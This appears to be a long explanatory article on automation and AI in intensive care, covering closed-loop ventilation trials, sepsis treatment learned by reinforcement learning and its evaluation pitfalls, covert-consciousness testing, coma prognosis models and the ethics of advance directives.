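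## What does automation decide in intensive care, and has it helped patients?

Some intensive care ventilators already adjust themselves toward targets that staff set, and researchers have tested similar controllers for sedation and blood pressure. These devices usually hold their targets better than people do, but no large trial has shown that they improve survival or speed recovery. Other programs use hospital records to learn which treatments to recommend, but hardly anyone has tested them on patients.

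### A ventilator that adjusts itself

On her fourth day in a coma, the woman who had the bowel operation might be on INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automatic mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. A clip on her finger estimates her oxygen saturation, the share of her hemoglobin carrying oxygen. Another sensor measures the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out. The ventilator also measures her airway pressure and detects any breaths she starts herself.

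It uses these readings to control four settings. To correct her oxygen level, it changes the percentage of oxygen in the gas and the pressure that keeps her lungs partly inflated between breaths (PEEP). To correct her carbon dioxide level, it changes the size and rate of her breaths.

Large breaths can overstretch the lungs, but small, fast ones waste much of the air, because roughly 150 milliliters of every breath only fills the airways, where no gas exchange takes place. Twelve breaths of 500 milliliters a minute therefore deliver 4.2 liters of useful air, while breaths of 300 milliliters would have to come 28 times a minute to deliver the same amount. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal for intensive care doctors, explains that the software uses formulas from respiratory physiology to find the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work.

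In the automated ventilation that Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, staff still enter the patient's sex and measured height, choose target ranges for oxygen and carbon dioxide, and correct those ranges after the first blood test. They can override the ventilator at any time. In *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, the protocol for a trial after heart surgery, PEEP (the pressure left in the lungs at the end of each breath) also has to stay between 5 and 12 centimeters of water.

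Staff can also change the targets by picking a condition from a short menu. The standard oxygen target is 92 to 96%. If staff choose "brain injury", as they might for someone whose heart had stopped, the oxygen target rises to 95 to 99%, the carbon dioxide target tightens to about 35 mmHg, and staff set PEEP by hand. Carbon dioxide affects blood flow to the brain, so the wrong menu choice could harm the woman even if the ventilator met every target.

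This is mostly dose authority, but a function called QuickWean also lets the ventilator change its own target, by a fixed rule that staff have accepted. When staff switch it on, the ventilator gradually reduces its support and lets the patient's carbon dioxide rise slightly higher than before, which encourages her to breathe for herself. The ventilator can also run a 30-minute test of breathing with minimal support. Doctors still decide when to take the tube out.

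### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports ACTiVE, the first large trial of this system. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomized adults to INTELLiVENT-ASV or conventional ventilation within an hour of being put on a ventilator. The researchers analyzed 1,201 patients.

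The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days out of the first 28 that a patient spent alive and off the ventilator. Anyone who died scored zero. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The interval includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial found no benefit.

| Outcome | Automated | Conventional |
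|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The machine did control breathing better. Among the 13% of patients with enough detailed data, 26.9% of the automated group were in the worst of the trial's ventilation zones, compared with 45.0% of the conventional group. Rescue treatment, mainly turning the patient face down, was also less common in the automated group. However, neither that difference nor the one in severe lack of oxygen remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

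Several reasons could explain why better control did not change the main outcome. Doctors decided when to remove the tube in both groups, so a patient the machine had weaned early still had to wait for a doctor's decision. Conventional care was also very good. Patients in both groups were already getting breaths of a safe size when they joined the study, and staff checked at least three times a day whether each patient was ready to come off the ventilator. A ward with fewer nurses might gain more from automation.

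Many of the patients also had problems that a ventilator cannot fix. About a quarter were ventilated because of a cardiac arrest and another quarter because of a neurological problem. The woman in the example needs a ventilator because she is unconscious, and steadier oxygen will probably not wake her sooner.

None of the patients could consent before enrollment, so the researchers used deferred consent. They enrolled each patient immediately, sought written consent from a proxy within 72 hours, and asked the patient after recovery. They had to drop 313 of the 1,514 people randomized because they never got consent. The losses were similar in both groups, which makes it less likely that they seriously distorted the results. The protocol lists Hamilton Medical's research department among its authors' affiliations.

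The Bottom Line concludes that the automatic mode is safe and might reduce the work of doctors and nurses. The conclusion about safety is reasonable for hospitals like these, but the one about work still needs a trial that measures workload.

### Sedation and blood pressure

Many ventilated patients need sedatives to tolerate the breathing tube. *Automated sedation outperforms manual administration of propofol and remifentanil* (Le Guen, Liu and colleagues, 2013) compared manual dosing with a controller guided by the bispectral index (BIS), an EEG-based measure of sedation depth, in patients who needed deep sedation. The controller kept the BIS between 40 and 60 more consistently and used about half as much propofol. It changed the propofol rate about 39 times an hour, compared with twice an hour by hand.

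Whether a patient should be that deeply sedated is a separate question. Intensive care doctors now generally prefer lighter sedation, and ACTiVE encouraged staff to stop sedatives once a day. A controller could hold the woman's BIS at 50 for three days with hardly any error, but this would prevent anyone from seeing whether she was starting to wake.

A newer trial aims to use as little propofol as possible. The University of Chile's *Clinical Performance of the Automated Closed-loop Minimum Viable Prototype* describes a crossover study in which each of 20 deeply sedated patients spends five hours on automatic control and five on usual care, in random order. The registry lists the study as completed but gives no results. The study excluded patients with brain damage from lack of oxygen, so its findings would not apply to many people in a coma after cardiac arrest.

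Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. The most common is norepinephrine, and nurses usually adjust it by hand. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) covers six randomized trials of automatic control, with a total of 215 patients. Automation increased the share of time that blood pressure was within the target range by 34 percentage points, or about 41 minutes in every two hours. It reduced the share of time that blood pressure was low by 18 points.

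The trials were too small to show whether patients did better. The relative risk of a major complication was 0.73, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so automation might have prevented most major complications or more than tripled them. Most of the intensive care trials lasted only two to four hours. Staff chose the blood pressure targets, which ranged from 65–75 mmHg after heart surgery to 80–90 mmHg after major abdominal surgery.

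The most striking result is from a 2008 study in which Merouani and colleagues used a controller to wean 19 patients with septic shock off norepinephrine, while doctors weaned another 20. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* gives the median duration of shock as 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it. But the researchers counted shock as over when the drug stopped, so a controller that lowered the dose promptly would shorten shock by that definition even if the patients recovered no faster.

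There is even less evidence on automatic fluid delivery alone. One of the six trials, in 38 surgical patients, combined it with a vasopressor controller, so the trial cannot show what the automatic fluid delivery contributed.

### How a program learns to treat sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, and excess fluid can leak into the tissues and damage them.

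Reinforcement learning treats this as a series of decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the method using records from 19,275 patients:

1. **State.** Every four hours, the program summarizes the patient's condition from 47 measurements and other details, and puts similar patients into the same group.
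2. **Action.** It considers five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible treatments.
3. **Reward.** It scores +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with nothing in between.
4. **Policy.** It learns from the records where each treatment tended to lead, and picks the one with the highest expected score in each state.

The fourth step requires looking ahead. Suppose that from the woman's present state, a higher vasopressor dose leads to a state worth +60 in 70% of cases and to one worth −20 in the rest. Its expected score is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36. If a lower dose gives her an even chance of each state, its expected score is 20, so the program recommends the higher dose. The program calculates the values of the later states in the same way, working backward from survival or death.

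Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the best-known early example, the AI Clinician, on 17,083 intensive care admissions (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. They estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

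*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program with a narrower task. The program, OVISS, decides each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already on norepinephrine. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on the records of 10,217 others from 227 US hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while doctors had done so in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on less norepinephrine, at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' actions matched the program's decisions, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

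### Why old records mislead

Nobody had treated these patients with the new policies, so the researchers had to estimate from past cases what would have happened, a method called off-policy evaluation.

One problem is confounding by severity. Sicker patients get more drugs and are also more likely to die, so the drugs can look harmful unless the program's data include everything the doctors used to judge how sick a patient was. Gottesman and colleagues found that their own programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the programs favored minimal treatment even though almost none of these patients had received it.

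Confounding also undermines the finding that patients did best when doctors agreed with the AI Clinician. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that chose doses at random and another that never gave either treatment. Both curves were similar to the AI Clinician's, with the lowest mortality where doctors' doses were closest to the policy's. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

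The other problem is that few past patients received the treatments the new policy would have chosen. Researchers often give each past patient a weight:

w = ∏ p_new(a | s) / p_doctors(a | s)

Here p_new is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment *a* that the patient received in state *s*, and p_doctors is the probability that doctors would. The symbol ∏ multiplies the ratios for all the time steps. If the new policy recommends only one treatment in each state, a single step where the patient received a different treatment makes the product zero and removes the patient from the calculation.

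Matches therefore quickly become rare as stays get longer. The average stay in these records was 13 time steps. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match it for all 13. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, so they were not typical.

The calculation can then favor an absurd policy. In one test, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, because the only patients whose treatment matched it had been well enough to go without them. The estimates also depend on how researchers model the doctors' choices, which *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) illustrates with four different models. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal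 treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the system's developers denied that their method favored the least sick patients but acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

Larger databases have not solved this. The formula (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight, measures how many patients an estimate effectively depends on. The result is 500 if 500 patients count equally, and 1 if one patient has all the weight. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, the result for 44,894 patients was only 94. For one learned sepsis policy in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the result for 500 patients was 1.

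OVISS is stronger than the early work because it makes a single yes-or-no choice and its developers tested it at many hospitals. It also passed two checks for false associations, but its association with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the developers used two-hour time steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. An unmeasured factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%.

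Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that OVISS had no data on some obvious possible confounders, such as whether patients got the right antibiotics in time. They also compare its result with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together suggest a 5% reduction in the risk of death but are compatible with no reduction. A 19% reduction in the odds of death from better timing alone would therefore be surprising.

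Starting vasopressin earlier may still be a good idea. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomized trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compares starting the drug when patients are on a low dose of other vasopressors with starting it when they are on a high dose, and the main outcome is 28-day mortality. The trial will test the general advice to start early, but not whether OVISS can pick the right hour for each patient. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* (2025) reports that the researchers plan to try OVISS in hospitals.

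### Survival as a reward

Even with perfect data, the AI Clinician's score would count all patients alive after 90 days as equal successes, whether they went home or remained permanently bedridden in nursing care.

This can change which treatment the program recommends. In an invented example, treatment A saves 60 patients in 100, but 30 of the survivors never live independently again. Treatment B saves 55, and 10 of them lose their independence. The average reward is 20 for A and 10 for B, so the program recommends A to everyone. For a patient who would consider permanent dependence no better than death, A gives a 30% chance of an acceptable result and B gives 45%, so the program would choose the wrong treatment for her even though it made no medical error.

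A program rewarded for patient survival also counts a death as a failure when it follows a decision to limit life support, even if the patient would have wanted to stop. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) notes that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients unless the family has decided to end it. A program trained on such records may therefore learn to count stopping treatment as a mistake, even when stopping was the goal.

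Adding more measurements to the reward does not necessarily bring it closer to what patients want. OVISS also gives points for improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measures. According to Murray and colleagues, a death subtracts 20 points and a reduction in the norepinephrine dose adds one. Ignoring the other terms, dose reductions in 20 separate hours would cancel out a death. The developers presumably did not intend this, but the program optimizes the reward as they wrote it.

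Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja, in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, argue that useful rewards must balance several aims, such as steady blood pressure and kidney protection, but these are still medical aims. A reward that included patients' independence would need records of how survivors lived afterwards, and Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' mental abilities or daily functioning. Comfort is also hard to learn from records of people who could not describe their pain.

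By the fourth day of the woman's coma, her husband can say what she would accept. A program trained only on survival cannot use his answer, so her doctors would have to check each recommendation against what he said.

### What has reached the bedside

Few of these systems have been tested in a randomized trial. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten trials, with about 100,000 patients in total, found in a search up to November 2025. Five tested AI and five tested other computerized advice. In eight trials, the system improved some part of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse, but it reduced mortality in only two.

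Those two systems predicted sepsis and gave early warning of deterioration. They flagged patients for staff, who chose the treatment, so their success is weak evidence about programs like OVISS. Warning systems also vary widely in quality. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that a widely used sepsis alert from the records company Epic missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

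A treatment program can first run silently, making recommendations that clinicians do not see while researchers compare them with what happens. Kildal (2026), in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, describes plans for such testing at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, starting with advice on when to remove a breathing tube. Silent trials can reveal missing data and dangerous suggestions, but not whether patients would do better, because nobody follows the advice.

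In intensive care, general-purpose language models mainly work with text. They can summarize long records and find details in doctors' notes that the structured parts of the record often lack, such as a patient's other illnesses and goals of care. In *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Drudi, Matta and colleagues favor supporting roles like these over autonomous decisions. Researchers have also begun to use language models to choose sepsis treatments, but so far they have evaluated the results mostly on old records, which has the problems described above.

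A summary can still influence the goals of treatment. Suppose a nurse wrote down before the operation that the woman would never accept long-term dialysis, and the model leaves this out of a one-page summary. If her kidneys fail, a doctor who reads only the summary may start dialysis without knowing there is a reason to ask her husband about it.

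## Can a machine tell whether an unresponsive person is aware or will recover?

The woman's husband may know that she would rather die than be permanently dependent on others, but he cannot apply that knowledge until someone tells him whether she is likely to recover. Whoever makes that forecast comes close to having goal authority. According to *Part 11*, the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on care after cardiac arrest, most deaths from brain injury in these patients happen because doctors and families withdraw life support after a poor forecast.

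Many deaths after head injuries are also linked to withdrawal of life support. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* cites a study of Canadian trauma centers in which 32% of patients with serious brain injuries died, and 70% of those deaths were linked to withdrawal of life support. Doctors sometimes decide to withdraw it on the day of admission, as they did for 18 of the 45 patients in *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* who died after such a decision.

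Machines now contribute to judgments about whether an unresponsive patient is aware and whether she will recover. These are separate questions, because a patient who is aware may never live independently again, and one who is deeply unconscious may wake a week later.

### Coma, vegetative state and covert consciousness

Doctors classify unresponsive patients mainly by their behavior. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes coma as the absence of both wakefulness and awareness. In a vegetative state, which many clinicians now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the patient opens her eyes and has sleep-wake cycles but shows no awareness of her surroundings. She may grimace or cry, but many doctors regard these as reflexes. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows some awareness, for example by following a moving object with her eyes or sometimes obeying a command.

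Patients with covert consciousness respond to spoken commands in their brain activity but not in any visible way. Researchers often call this condition cognitive motor dissociation, although the expert panel in *Consensus on covert awareness* preferred "covert awareness". These patients may appear to be in a coma, a vegetative state or the lower range of the minimally conscious state.

### Testing for a response to commands

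The best-known early case was a young woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how Owen and colleagues tested her in 2006 with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home. Each task increased blood flow in a different set of regions, as it did in healthy volunteers.

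An unstable patient cannot easily go into a scanner, so researchers developed a bedside version using brain-wave recordings (electroencephalography, or EEG). The version that Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University developed works roughly as follows:

1. The patient hears repeated commands to keep opening and closing a hand, and then to stop.
2. Software cuts the recording into short segments and measures the strength of the brain waves at different frequencies.
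3. A machine-learning program uses some of the segments to learn the difference between this patient's "move" and "stop" activity, then tries to sort segments it has not seen.
4. The result is positive if the program sorts them better than chance would explain.

The program looks for any consistent difference between the EEG recordings for the two commands, whether or not awareness caused it. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* therefore warns that a badly designed test can misclassify electrical interference as brain activity.

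*Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury* (Claassen, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 104 patients in one intensive care unit. The tests detected brain activation in 16 of them (15%), at a median of four days after injury. A year later, 7 of those 16 could function independently for eight hours a day, compared with 12 of 84 patients without detected activation. Activation was detected less often after oxygen deprivation, the injury a cardiac arrest causes, than after bleeding or trauma.

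*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centers. Of the 241 who did not visibly obey commands, 60 (25%) responded to commands on fMRI or EEG. This percentage can't be taken as the share of all such patients who are aware, because half of the participants had been injured at least 7.9 months earlier and had already survived the period when most withdrawals of life support happen. The rate also ranged from 2% to 45% between centers.

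The other 112 participants could obey commands at the bedside or had recovered further, yet only 43 of them (38%) passed the brain test, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. The test is demanding. Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious* reports that each command lasted 15 to 30 seconds and that patients had to respond through six to eight sessions. Hawkins describes a patient who failed an fMRI test, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

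Newer tests use other signals. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, a portable device that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain found responses in 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients. SeeMe, a computer vision program described in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, detects facial movements too small for doctors to notice. It detected eye-opening on command in 30 comatose patients, 4.1 days earlier than clinicians, who detected it in 25. Doctors can check its results more easily than a brain signal because they can replay the video.

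### False signs of awareness

A positive result can also be wrong. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran ten published analyses on EEG recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Three of the analyses gave positive results for 14% to 23% of patients with ordinary clinical recordings, and for 12% to 27% of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. The other seven gave positive results for 0% to 7% of the first group.

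One of the three, a 2011 method, treated several measurements from the same command as independent, which made small differences look more certain than they were. After a correction, its false-positive rate in new patients fell from 22.9% to 0.8%. Repeating a test also raises the chance of a false positive. With one method, 14% of patients had a positive result after a single run, but 63% had at least one after seven. Doctors have good reason to repeat these tests, because awareness fluctuates, but they need a stricter threshold each time they add a run.

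Claassen's method did better, with false-positive rates of 6.9% in the first group of patients and 3.4% in the second. At those rates, about 4 to 7 of the 104 patients in the 2019 study would have tested positive without following any command. In the study, 16 patients tested positive, and they recovered more often than the others, so some of the positive results were probably real. The comparison is approximate because Gorenshtein and colleagues did not test patients who heard commands and failed to follow them. They also had to rebuild most of the ten analyses, and independent rebuilds of two of them gave different results.

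Even a test with no statistical errors would leave a philosophical problem. *From detection to decision* argues that brain activity alone cannot establish awareness, because researchers normally validate measures of consciousness against people's reports, and unresponsive patients cannot report anything.

### Forecasting recovery

Doctors currently forecast recovery after cardiac arrest by combining several tests. Resuscitation Council UK, summarizing the 2025 European guideline, lists six signs of a poor outcome:

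- absent pupil and corneal (blink) reflexes
- no response in the brain's outer layer to electrical stimulation of a nerve in the wrist
- a "highly malignant" EEG, in which brain activity is absent or comes only in bursts
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- prolonged muscle jerks
- severe damage on a brain scan

Two or more of these signs make a poor outcome likely if the patient is still unconscious at least 72 hours after cardiac arrest and drugs or other problems do not explain the results.

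Software could find patterns that doctors miss. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* describes a neural network that analyzed five-minute EEG recordings taken 12 hours after cardiac arrest. It identified 58% of the patients who later had poor outcomes without wrongly flagging anyone who recovered. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 48% of those who had good outcomes.

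Many recent models are trained on I-CARE, a database of EEG recordings from 1,020 patients at seven hospitals. *Robust EEG Characteristics for Predicting Neurological Recovery from Coma After Cardiac Arrest* also uses this database. In 2023 the research platform PhysioNet held a contest using these data. It ranked models by the share of poor outcomes they correctly predicted while wrongly predicting a poor outcome for no more than 5% of patients who recovered. That limit is useful for comparing software but lax for a decision about life support. If 400 of 1,000 patients could recover, a model at the limit would wrongly predict a poor outcome for 20 of them.

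A model that predicts well on one database may also predict poorly at other hospitals. *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction* (2026) identifies an overlooked problem in models trained in several stages, where information from the test patients can leak into training and make the model look better than it is. The model in *Artificial intelligence applied to post-resuscitation ECGs for early prognostication* uses heart tracings instead of EEG and was trained on patients from one Italian region. Its developers say it still needs testing on patients from other countries and in a prospective study. Until a model passes such tests, doctors should not use its forecast as a reason to withdraw support.

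A better forecast does not always change care. In *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring*, continuous EEG let doctors forecast the outcome for more patients, but the course of care changed little.

### How a wrong forecast comes true

All these error rates depend on what happened to the patients after the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a poor outcome for 40 of 100 comatose patients. If everyone stayed on life support, 8 of those 40 would recover, as would 42 of the other 60. The false-positive rate is the share of patients able to recover for whom the model predicts a poor outcome, here 8 of 50, or 16%.

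Now suppose that doctors believe the model and withdraw support from all 40, who then die.

| | Everyone stays on support | Support withdrawn from the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, poor outcome or death | 32 | 40 |
| Flagged, recovered | 8 | 0 |
| Not flagged, recovered | 42 | 42 |
| Not flagged, poor outcome or death | 18 | 18 |
| Measured false-positive rate | 16% | 0% |

Eight people who could have recovered died, and their deaths were recorded as correct predictions. A model that predicted no recovery for 40 patients chosen at random would also have a measured false-positive rate of zero if all of them then died.

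The distortion is large even if doctors do not always follow the model. If they withdraw support from 30 of the 40 patients, including 6 of the 8 who could have recovered, the measured false-positive rate is 2 out of 44, or 4.5%. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers call a sign highly specific when its false-positive rate is below 5%, a standard this model would meet.

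*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that doctors cannot learn from such errors, because the patient's death removes the evidence. Software can make this worse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that a model may learn from outcomes that its own forecasts caused. In the example, a model retrained on the new records would learn that patients like those eight always die.

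*Biaxialformer* (2025), which presents one of the models trained on the I-CARE dataset, classes severe disability, permanent unconsciousness and death as a "poor" outcome. A death after treatment is withdrawn therefore gets the same label as a death that no treatment could have prevented. The label also treats a severely disabled but conscious life as equivalent to death, which some patients would dispute.

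### Studying patients who stay on support

The most direct remedy is to test forecasts where doctors rarely withdraw life support. In some countries withdrawal is not routine, for cultural or religious reasons, and Benghanem and colleagues report that standard tests perform about as well there as elsewhere.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose life-sustaining therapy was not withdrawn in the first four weeks. Tests in the first week wrongly pointed to a poor outcome for some patients. Among those who later had good outcomes, pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in 5 of 29 (17%), and 2 of 19 (11%) had a highly malignant EEG. With the latest results available by day 14, these errors fell to 1 of 33 and 0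 of 20, and nobody with two or more bad signs had a good outcome.

These results make it unlikely that most of the standard tests' accuracy comes from withdrawal. However, only 20 patients with good outcomes had both the EEG and the reflex test by day 14, so even with no errors among them, the true false-positive rate for that pair could be as high as 17%. Combining two or more signs also identified fewer than a quarter of patients with poor outcomes. The study left out 39 patients who had early withdrawal. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly on continued support, which is reassuring, but nobody can know how they would have fared. A new EEG model would need its own study of this kind, because evidence about the older tests does not apply to it.

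Waiting also helps. The American Heart Association advises doctors to combine the results at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature returns to normal and sedatives stop. If the woman's temperature was normal and her doctors stopped her sedatives 36 hours after the arrest, they should wait until the middle of the fifth day. Benghanem and colleagues cite patients who woke 12 to 25 days after their hearts restarted, although good outcomes after such delays are rare. But during the wait, a patient may begin to breathe without the ventilator and survive for years in a condition she would have refused.

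Full blinding is difficult. In the TEMP-CARE trial of fever treatment, whose protocol is *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the doctor who makes the forecast does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawing life support. This makes the comparison of treatments fairer, but the forecast can still influence others' decisions. To test a forecast properly, researchers would have to hide it from everyone treating the patient. Even then, the doctors might withdraw support because of other tests that usually agree with the hidden one. The researchers would also face a hard choice about whether to reveal the hidden result if it suggested that a patient about to lose support would recover.

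Developers can change the training data instead. The model in *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* was trained only on survivors, so that premature withdrawals of life support would not bias its predictions. It makes a recommendation only when recovery looks likely and otherwise leaves the forecast to doctors. This is a sensible limit on its authority, since a wrong prediction of recovery usually leads to more treatment, which doctors can stop later. But survivors are not typical of all comatose patients, and the model may overestimate the chances of patients who resemble those who died.

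### What a positive test allows

If the woman's EEG shows a response to commands on the fifth day, her doctors would have good reason to repeat the test, examine her more carefully and postpone any withdrawal of treatment based on her apparent unconsciousness. They should also speak to her as someone who may hear them and consider whether she is in pain. Hawkins would go further and presume that every such patient may be conscious, whatever the test result. Talking to her on that presumption carries little risk, but drugs for pain she may not have could make her less alert.

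Detecting covert consciousness would not settle whether to continue life support. Hawkins cites evidence that about 60% of patients with covert consciousness do not regain even partial independence. The patient's husband might take the finding as a reason to wait, or he might know that being aware and unable to move is what she feared most. How much such a finding should count against a written directive is a separate question.

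In a 2010 study by Monti and colleagues, one patient answered yes-or-no questions in an fMRI scanner by imagining tennis for one answer and walking through familiar places for the other. He correctly answered five of six questions about his life. This is strong evidence that he understood them, but most patients who pass a command test have not shown that they can answer questions this way.

Repeating a question reduces random errors. If each answer has an 80% chance of matching what the patient means, asking five times and taking the majority raises that to 94%. Repetition does not help if the patient is exhausted, confused or has misunderstood the question, and each extra round makes exhaustion more likely.

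A reliable yes or no is not enough for consent, because it directly supplies only one of the four elements of decision-making capacity, the expression of a choice. Doctors could check a patient's understanding with factual questions, but they would find it much harder to tell whether she appreciates her own situation and can reason about it. She also cannot ask anything or propose an alternative. If she answers "no" to continuing the ventilator, she may mean that she wants to die, that the tube hurts, or that she does not believe she can recover. Hawkins concludes that only a small subset of these patients will probably be able to give informed consent this way.

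People who lose all movement to a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) may be different, because their thinking can remain largely intact and they can discuss their wishes before they lose speech. For patients with severe brain injuries, *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* describes the bioethicist Joseph Fins's "mosaic" approach, which bases the decision on both the patient's own signals and a proxy's judgment.

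How much staff should rely on her answer depends on what would happen if they misread it. If the woman answers "yes" when a nurse asks whether she is in pain, the nurse can arrange pain relief and ask again an hour later. If she answers "no" when asked whether she wants to stay on the ventilator, the doctors should treat her pain, repeat the question in different words on different days, and tell her husband what she answered. They should not switch off the ventilator based on that signal alone.

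## Can a machine follow an advance directive?

Suppose the woman in the coma had signed an advance directive before her operation. If it was in the hospital's records, software could probably find and summarize it. Deciding whether it covers her present condition is much harder, and people often disagree about that. The automatic devices that already treat unconscious people do not interpret directives; a defibrillator, for example, responds to a heart rhythm regardless of what the patient has signed.

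### Should an old document bind anyone?

The main philosophical dispute over directives concerns dementia, because a person with dementia may now want something she once refused. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for following her earlier decision. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he starts by asking why anyone should respect choices that seem bad for the person making them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, old directives would carry little weight, since people are poor judges of conditions they have never experienced.

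Dworkin rejects this answer because we also respect choices that people know are against their interests. A patient may give up a treatment she needs so that someone else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, and deciding how to be treated in dementia is part of that.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he still has capacity, he has changed his mind and doctors should give him the blood. If the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy, at least if he will recover and be appalled by it. The later regret isn't enough to explain this, because we would give blood to a competent man who begged for it, even if we were sure he would regret it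 tomorrow. Dworkin's explanation is that the deranged man has lost the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. He calls the authority of such decisions "precedent autonomy".

The usual test case is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She painted, enjoyed her sandwiches and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that she had earlier signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness. Should doctors follow that directive and let her die if she now catches pneumonia?

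Dworkin thought they should, and argued in 1993 that this was also better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his claim rests on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying music. Critical interests concern whether what a person values comes true, even if the person never experiences it. For example, it can still make sense to preserve a sailor's beloved boat for his sake after he dies. Dworkin argued that Margo likewise still has an interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading, though she no longer remembers thinking so.

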